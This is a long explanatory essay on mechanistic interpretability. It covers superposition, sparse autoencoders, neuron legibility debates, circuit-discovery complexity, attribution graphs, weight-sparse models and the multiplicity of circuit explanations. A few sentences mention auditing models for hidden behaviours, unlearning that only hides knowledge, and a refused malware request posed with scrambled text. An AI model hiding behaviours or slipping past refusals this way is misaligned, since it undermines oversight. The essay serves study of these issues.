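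Many neurons have no obvious single meaning. One in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. One piece of knowledge can also involve many neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

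### Five features in two dimensions

For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the storage of features in overlapping directions. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied it in networks small enough to draw. One of these took in five numbers, each giving the strength of one feature, squeezed them into two numbers, and had to restore the original five. If wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i in the two-dimensional middle, the network's reconstruction of that feature is

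x̂ᵢ = ReLU( Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

Here xⱼ is the strength of feature j, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Training adjusts the directions and constants to make the squared errors small, with more weight on the more important features.

If all the directions were at right angles, wᵢ · wⱼ would be zero for any two different features, and the features wouldn't mix. But a plane has room for only two such directions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were active on about a fifth of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When they were rarer still, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

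In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. If each direction has length one, neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31 and the others by cos 144° = −0.81. The table gives the sum in the formula for each feature, before adding the constant and applying the ReLU, when each feature is either on (1) or off (0).

| Reading for | Only 1 is on | 1 and 2 are on | 1 and 3 are on |
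|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| Feature 2 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| Feature 3 | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Feature 4 | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Feature 5 | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is on, adding a constant of −0.31 cancels the false positive readings for its neighbours. The ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so the large overlaps of −0.81 cause no error. This leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest, and the network can scale the 0.69 back up to 1 by making its directions slightly longer. If features 1 and 2 are both on, the network detects the right pair but overstates their strength. If features 1 and 3 are on, it misses both and gives a positive reading for feature 2, which is off.

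Such errors matter less when features rarely coincide. If each of the five features is on independently with probability p, the chance that two or more are on is 1 − (1−p)⁵ − 5p(1−p)⁴. This is 81% for p = 0.5 and about 0.1% for p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, a network that stored only two features would make a mistake on about 3% of inputs, those where at least one of the other three was on. Superposition causes errors on about a thirtieth as many inputs. Most concepts are at least this rare in text. For example, few sentences are about Korean grammar, and even fewer are about both Korean grammar and the fronts of cars.

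Real models have far more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the number of directions that can fit while every pair's overlap stays below a given small limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even when 40 other features are active, their overlaps with a given feature partly cancel and typically add up to only about 0.1.

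If the two numbers in the middle of the small network were neurons, they would be hard to interpret. If the first neuron lies along w₁, its activations for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it responds to all of them. Feature 2 produces 0.31 on the first neuron and 0.95 on the second, so neither neuron alone identifies it.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition, though. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes. For example, a network might store two features in two neurons, with the features' directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

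### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does store features in overlapping directions, an interpreter needs to find those directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. The main tool for this has been the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and save the activations x at one point in the network.
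2. An encoder turns each x into a much longer list, f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ). Each entry of f corresponds to one candidate feature.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original from that list, as x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is a direction of length one, and the entry fᵢ sets how much of direction i to add.
4. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the loss L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.
5. Researchers look at the texts on which each fᵢ is highest, give the feature a label, and test the label with an intervention.

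The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Without the second term, the choice between equally accurate reconstructions would be arbitrary. In the pentagon, for instance, the point w₁ can be reconstructed perfectly as one unit of w₁ or as 1.62 units each of w₂ and w₅. The one-feature reconstruction adds λ to the loss and the two-feature one adds 3.24λ, so training favours the one-feature reconstruction, which is also the correct one.

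In 2023 a team at Anthropic applied the method to a language model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. The team found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. A rater who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. Turning a feature up also changed the model's output in the expected way. A year later Anthropic extracted millions of features from its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers greatly increased its activity, the model described itself as the bridge.

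These successes made sparse autoencoders the standard tool, but the autoencoders leave part of each activation unexplained. One way to measure how much the missing part matters is to replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at one layer, with the best autoencoders of the time, usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers means replacing several sets of activations, which can make the predictions even worse.

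Bushnaq also explained why published scores looked better than this. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is the same size as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but it undoes far more training, because the last small improvements take the most computing power. So an autoencoder might miss half of a model's features, or even nine-tenths, and raise the loss only a little. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the point seemed right but that converting a rise in loss into computing power is hard to do accurately. He still guessed that the method could be useful.

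The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, and no particular size gives the true list. A larger dictionary gives a finer view of the model. With a large one, the 2023 team found hundreds of features for the word "the", such as one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. The loss function encourages this kind of splitting. Suppose the model uses two perpendicular directions, one for "the" and one for physics. Describing "the" in a physics paper with both takes two units of activation, for a penalty of 2λ. One merged feature, pointing halfway between them, describes the same activation perfectly with 1.41 units, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favors merging the two even if the model keeps them separate, and a larger dictionary has room for more such combinations.

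Labels can also be more precise than the features they describe. The AI model Claude labelled one of the features for the word "the" as active on that word "especially in materials science writing", but the feature sometimes seemed to be active on "each" and "with" too. Its effect on the output was easier to describe. It made words such as "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering" more likely to come next. An interpreter who relied on the label would know roughly where the feature usually appears, but little about what it does.

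### Circles and curves

Both superposition and the sparse autoencoder assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, with more of the concept further along it. Some concepts have a different shape. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models place the days of the week on a circle. If Monday is day 0, day k sits at

(cos(360°k/7), sin(360°k/7))

within a plane of the activation space. On a straight line Monday and Sunday would be as far apart as possible, but on the circle they are neighbours. The circle also makes it easy to do arithmetic. To add three days, the model can rotate the point by 3 × 360°/7, or about 154 degrees, and this takes Friday round to Monday with no special rule for the end of the week. When the researchers moved the point to another place on the circle, the model's answers to questions such as "two days from Monday" changed to match, which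 is evidence that it uses the circle.

An autoencoder could describe these activations with seven features, one for each day. Each label would be correct, and the reconstruction could be very good. But the list wouldn't show that Sunday comes before Monday or that adding days is a rotation, which an interpreter needs to know to predict the model's answer to a new question.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a more elaborate case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains and whether the next word will fit. It represents the possible counts in order along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. This makes nearby counts easier to tell apart than they would be along a single direction, where 41 and 42 would be almost impossible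 to distinguish, and it takes up less space than a separate dimension for each count.

The model represents the line width on a curve similar to its curve of counts. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw on earlier tokens, rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two align when the line is nearly full. A sparse autoencoder covers the curve of counts with a series of overlapping features, each active over some range of counts. The researchers used these features to find the curve, but a person who had only the features would see detectors for different parts of a line and might not realise that together they make up a counter.

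### The dispute over legible neurons

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. He had helped establish the view he now disputes. He says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early examples.

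Cammarata's case begins with InceptionV1, where he and Chris Olah had found a circuit (a set of connected parts that carry out one computation) in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

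He also retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is the most relevant part of his evidence, because superposition predicts that unrelated features will share neurons when a network has less room. Instead, the neurons in his smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars, while a larger one had several for different kinds of car.

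Cammarata describes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

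Most of the remaining confusion, in his view, comes from the way neurons grow during training. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this process *recursive generalization*. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, although each step made sense. He acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough, since it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single function. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly for stories of other voyages and for steam engines.

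*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper, followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than any other, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

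The paper also tests written descriptions of neurons, which AI agents produced by running experiments. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is a lenient comparison. In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones a model had predicted from the description, token by token. Where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

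Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it, so a fact may involve many neurons and still be readable.

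This is good evidence against the old belief that a typical neuron is an arbitrary mixture. It is weaker evidence against superposition in general, because the residual stream is much more crowded than the neurons are. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 49,152 MLP neurons each, about 4.7 million in all, and each neuron adds its own vector to a residual stream with only 12,288 numbers per token, so those vectors cannot all be at right angles. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, therefore expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model but not in its MLP neurons, where she thinks the interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, the pentagon is a fair picture of how a model passes information between layers, but not of how it computes within them.

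The critics mostly objected to what Cammarata concluded from the neurons. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Nanda also finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. *Media Monitor* also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure can only be a rough guess, since there is no agreed unit for understanding. But he and Cammarata could both be right. Every transistor in the 6502 chip has a clear job as a switch, but knowing this did not show Jonas and Kording how the chip ran Donkey Kong.

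Cammarata accepts part of this. According to *Media Monitor*, he said that some people had taken his claims too far, that his findings were not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. For example, if a model detects deception only through the joint activity of 500 neurons, correct descriptions of each neuron might never mention deception.

The number of neurons is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises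 with size in the other three families that don't use a mixture of experts, by factors of 1.4 to 6.

inneratom-ai raises doubts about the single model behind Goodfire's sparsity figures as well. Tigges and colleagues left one group of neurons, which is active on every token, out of their cuts. Once those neurons count too, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. And in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity of the neurons came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on Goodfire's model. Nor does anyone outside the leading companies know whether the results hold for their unpublished architectures, as testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out, although the same post expects at least some of the work to carry over.

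Legible neurons have already been useful for narrower jobs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found neurons that detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered a model about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. They also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it.

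In each of these cases, the researchers were looking for something specific and needed only the neurons connected with it. Explaining a whole answer is a much larger task. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token. Describing each one in ten words would produce a text about five times as long as *War and Peace*, and it would still leave out how the neurons affect one another.

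## The cost of finding and checking an explanation

If every neuron in a model had an accurate label, an interpreter would still have to work out how the neurons work together. Researchers have done this almost completely for one very small network, which adds numbers. Even that explanation needed years of additions and corrections.

### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a network that adds two whole numbers, a and b, modulo 113, which means it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. The network is a transformer, the design behind current language models, but it has only one layer, 512 neurons and roughly 227,000 weights. It outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

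Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it abruptly became almost perfect on the other pairs too, a late improvement that researchers call *grokking*. By then it was using the following method:

1. Turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). This places each number on a circle. The frequency w is 2πk/113, and the network relies on five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
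2. Combine these to get the position of the sum on the circle:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, compute
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc),
 which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. Add up the results for the five frequencies and choose the c with the highest total.

One frequency would be enough in theory, but the correct answer would barely outscore the best wrong one. With k = 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

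No person would choose to add like this, but the method uses trigonometric identities found in school textbooks. Anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow it in a few minutes.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with that sum, the loss on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so most of the unexplained 5% was probably noise. Removing the five frequencies cut the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

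Nanda and colleagues also used this account to study grokking. They measured how much the five frequencies contributed at each stage of training and found that the rotation method had developed gradually while the network was still failing on new pairs. The network's sudden improvement came later, as training removed its memorised answers.

Still, the explanation was incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons in step 2 produce the right quantities, but not how they compute them. Some networks also use a different method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), describes how Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks that take the midpoint of the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Zhong's group named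 the original method the "clock" and the new one the "pizza", and found some networks that contained both. Another group proposed a general version of the clock for related tasks, such as combining permutations. A later team trained networks under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

McCracken and colleagues argue that all of these are versions of one scheme, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a way to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use this way. Instead, each frequency narrows the answer to numbers that lie close together on its own circle, and a few frequencies together single out one answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds a common structure, in which the discs in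 pizza networks are flattened versions of a torus, or doughnut shape, that appears in other networks. That result, too, covers only modular addition.

The addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied has only 12,769 possible inputs, few enough to test every one. GPT-3 has nearly 800,000 times as many weights, and nobody could test it on all its possible inputs.

### The search for a circuit

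In a larger model, researchers usually look for a circuit that accounts for one behaviour. Each part of the model can be in or out of the circuit, so a model with 100 parts has 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible circuits. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

A search can be easy even when there are a large number of candidates. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, but a person can sort one in a few minutes because sorting doesn't involve trying the orders one by one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) investigates whether circuit discovery has a similar shortcut. It covers multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) on their own, not whole language models.

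The basic problem is to find, for a network M, an input x and a size limit u, a circuit C of at most u neurons that produces the same output on its own, so that C(x) = M(x). This problem is *NP-complete*. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, because you can run it on x. But nobody knows a method of finding one that stays reasonably fast for every network as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

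| What the interpreter wants to find | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the same output on its own | NP-complete | Harder still |
| A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| A limited number of neurons that carry over another input's output when their activations are copied across | NP-complete | At least as hard |
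| A working circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential | Fast | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast | Unknown |

Even checking a proposed circuit is hard when it has to match the model on every possible input, because a single unusual input could refute it. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set and then fail elsewhere.

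The problem remains hard in general even if we accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest, or use networks with few layers. Adolfi and colleagues proved that approximate answers are hard to find in all five senses of "approximate" that they considered.

Looking for a less demanding kind of circuit helps more. To find a working circuit with at least one essential neuron, a researcher can remove neurons one at a time and stop just before the first removal that changes the output. This takes at most 100 tests for 100 neurons, but the circuit may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing. A popular program by Arthur Conmy and colleagues similarly goes through a model's components one by one, discarding those whose removal has little effect on the model's behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues therefore expect such programs to find useful circuits but not minimal ones, which fits the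 mixed results people have had with them.

These proofs concern the worst case. Assuming the usual conjectures, they imply that any fast method would fail on some networks, but training might never produce those networks. Timetabling is also NP-hard in general, yet schools draw up timetables every year. For a single input, researchers can translate the search for a small circuit into a standard logic problem, for which good software exists. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they say the evidence so far points the other way. Much of that evidence comes from search programs that give inconsistent or unfaithful circuits, and these failures may be partly due to the programs themselves. The addition network did have a helpful structure, with weights and activations so regular that Nanda and colleagues could recognise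 its method without searching through sub-circuits.

### Tracing a single answer

Researchers at Anthropic narrowed the task by explaining one token of output at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features that led to a token and their effects on one another:

1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and help to reproduce what the MLP neurons add at that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, has 30 million features.
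2. Run the model on a prompt and put the features in place of the neurons. Add an error term wherever the two disagree, and keep the original attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.
3. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature s on each later feature t as a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection from s to t.
4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and still explains about 80% of the behaviour.
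5. Group related features by hand, label the groups and test the result with interventions on the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also gave weaker evidence of memorisation, a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, even though the shortcut also existed.

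The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even there the researchers say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the analysis takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. An answer of 500 tokens would need 500 graphs, which at three hours each would take one person almost nine months of full-time work. Many of the graphs would be dull, but the interpreter would have to know which ones to skip.

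The graphs also don't show how the model determines where to attend. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) says that later work by Harish Kamath and colleagues made progress on explaining attention, but that the circuits it finds for attention are usually not simple.

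Error terms are another gap in the graph, because they influence the answer and nobody can interpret them. When someone used scrambled capitals and misspelled words to ask for malware, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. The graph also leaves out inactive features by default, although their inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and it answers partly because other features suppress them.

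Checking a graph takes further work, since the transcoder may reach the same result as the model by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues made corresponding changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The differences grew substantially over further layers.

An interpreter can't easily reuse the work done on one prompt to explain another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during", and no feature was active for all twelve.

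### How much a reader can take in

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Psychologists' estimates of how many separate items people can hold in mind at once range from about four to seven. Writing things down helps, and a mathematician can follow a proof of several hundred lines because each line depends on only a few others. Ameisen and colleagues want each feature to make sense on its own for much the same reason, so that nobody has to think about all of them at once. But if 300 features share 20,000 connections, each feature receives about 67 on average, far more than a typical line of a proof depends on.

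Grouping features makes a graph short enough to grasp but loses some detail. In the Dallas example, the Texas group includes a feature for law and government in Texas. The label "Texas" leaves out that narrower meaning. The omission hardly matters for explaining how the model names the capital, but it might mislead someone who used the label to predict the model's answer to a question about Texan courts.

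An interpreter therefore has to decide how much detail to give up. *Dmitry's Koan*, a 2025 post by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, argues that one can only interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision". At one extreme, an interpreter would try to explain every accident of training, including the noise. At the other, she could replace a language model with a table of which words tend to follow which short phrases. According to the post, such a table achieves most of the reduction in loss, though even a very small transformer predicts text better. Bushnaq's warning about the published scores of sparse autoencoders applies here too.

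Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the interpreter must choose how to measure precision. The right measure depends on what the interpreter plans to do with the explanation. For example, the trigonometric formula for the addition network explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores, which makes it sound slightly incomplete. But the formula has a lower loss than the network itself. And someone who wants to know how the neurons multiply cosines won't learn that from the formula.

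Vaintrob proposes simplifying the model before explaining it. A physicist who wants to study hydrogen atoms can heat the gas until the molecules break apart and the atoms remain. Similarly, a researcher could add noise to a model's weights until the behaviour of interest barely survives, then try to explain everything the degraded model still does. The hope is that memorised facts and other small complications disappear first. According to the discussion under the post, this will probably work less cleanly than in physics, where the forces operate at very different temperatures. In a neural network, the noise is likely to partly damage many behaviours before it completely removes any.

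### Models trained to be easier to explain

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained new models with simpler connections. These models are *weight-sparse*, meaning that most of their weights are zero. In an ordinary, or *dense*, model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly everything. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in every part of the model and set the others to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

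They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For every task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next. Removing the circuit ruined the model's performance on the task, while removing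 everything else barely affected it.

Another circuit controls whether the model closes a Python list with one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and the model uses two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long lists would cause mistakes. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model did fail on longer nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment beforehand. They met the practical standard of understanding in this case because they used their account of the circuit to correctly predict errors that nobody had seen.

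The work was still slow. Gao and colleagues analysed only three tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day. The circuits were also not cleanly separate from the rest of the model. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them. The components of the bracket circuit have 283, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. The researchers think it would be hard to trace the bracket circuit at all without a specific task to guide them.

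The loss in capability is much greater. A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Making a model sparser without enlarging it simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the leading dense ones.

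*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights. In sparse models, including the one that Gao and colleagues trained on code, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have explanations that pass the paper's two checks. Far fewer do in Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. Sparse models are therefore good for practising reading weights directly, but a weight can take part in several circuits and contribute something different to each.

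To learn about dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and passed the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The models had only four layers, so we don't yet know whether bridges would work for a large model.

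Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if the method can be scaled up, and they think people may need automated interpreters to understand them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. Building a sparse counterpart for only a narrow part of a leading model's behaviour, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests, would save effort but leave the rest unexplained.

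## Rival explanations that fit the same model

Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket circuit predicted mistakes that nobody had seen, which is strong evidence for it. But passing a test supports an explanation only if rival explanations would have failed it. Researchers seldom know how many rivals there are, though they can count them in a small enough network.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

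In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

A network can compute XOR from simpler operations in several ways. One is to compute "a or b" and "a and b", then answer 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another is to compute "a but not b" and "b but not a", then answer 1 if either is true. Both give the same answers, so an interpreter has to look inside the network to find out which one it uses, if either.

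Méloux and colleagues applied the field's usual criteria:

- A circuit has zero error if it gives the same answers as the whole network when everything else is removed.
- A reading of the circuit's neurons as logic gates is consistent if each neuron's value, read as 0 or 1, is always what its gate would compute from the values before it.
- An algorithm has perfect *interchange intervention accuracy* if copying an intermediate value from one input's run into another's always has the same effect on the network as on the algorithm.

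The algorithm that uses "a or b" and "a and b" illustrates the last criterion. On the input (1, 1), both are true, so the answer is 0. On (1, 0), "a and b" is false, and copying that value into the run on (1, 1) changes the answer to 1. So if a group of neurons stands for "a and b", copying their activations from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (1, 1) should make the network answer 1 too.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error in the network. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each. The researchers also started from the algorithms, trying only two, and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each. Most of these explanations contradict one another.

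Some rival explanations arise because graded activations are read as yes or no. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. A cut-off of 0.25 makes it an "or" neuron, while a cut-off of 0.75 makes it an "and" neuron. Some such readings are inconsistent with the neurons that come after it, but many still fit.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

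### Several circuits for one answer

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but we have a general reason to expect rivals there too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that many different sets of connections must produce nearly the same result. If the model's answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, the small differences between these circuits' results don't change it.

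These rival explanations are fairly harmless if they all work in the same way, like Quine's competing translation manuals. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. It reports that the resulting circuits had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied defensible choices that a researcher makes during the analysis, and its circuits were not interchangeable. The results don't strictly conflict, since the studies varied different things, but two careful researchers could evidently reach different explanations of the same behaviour.

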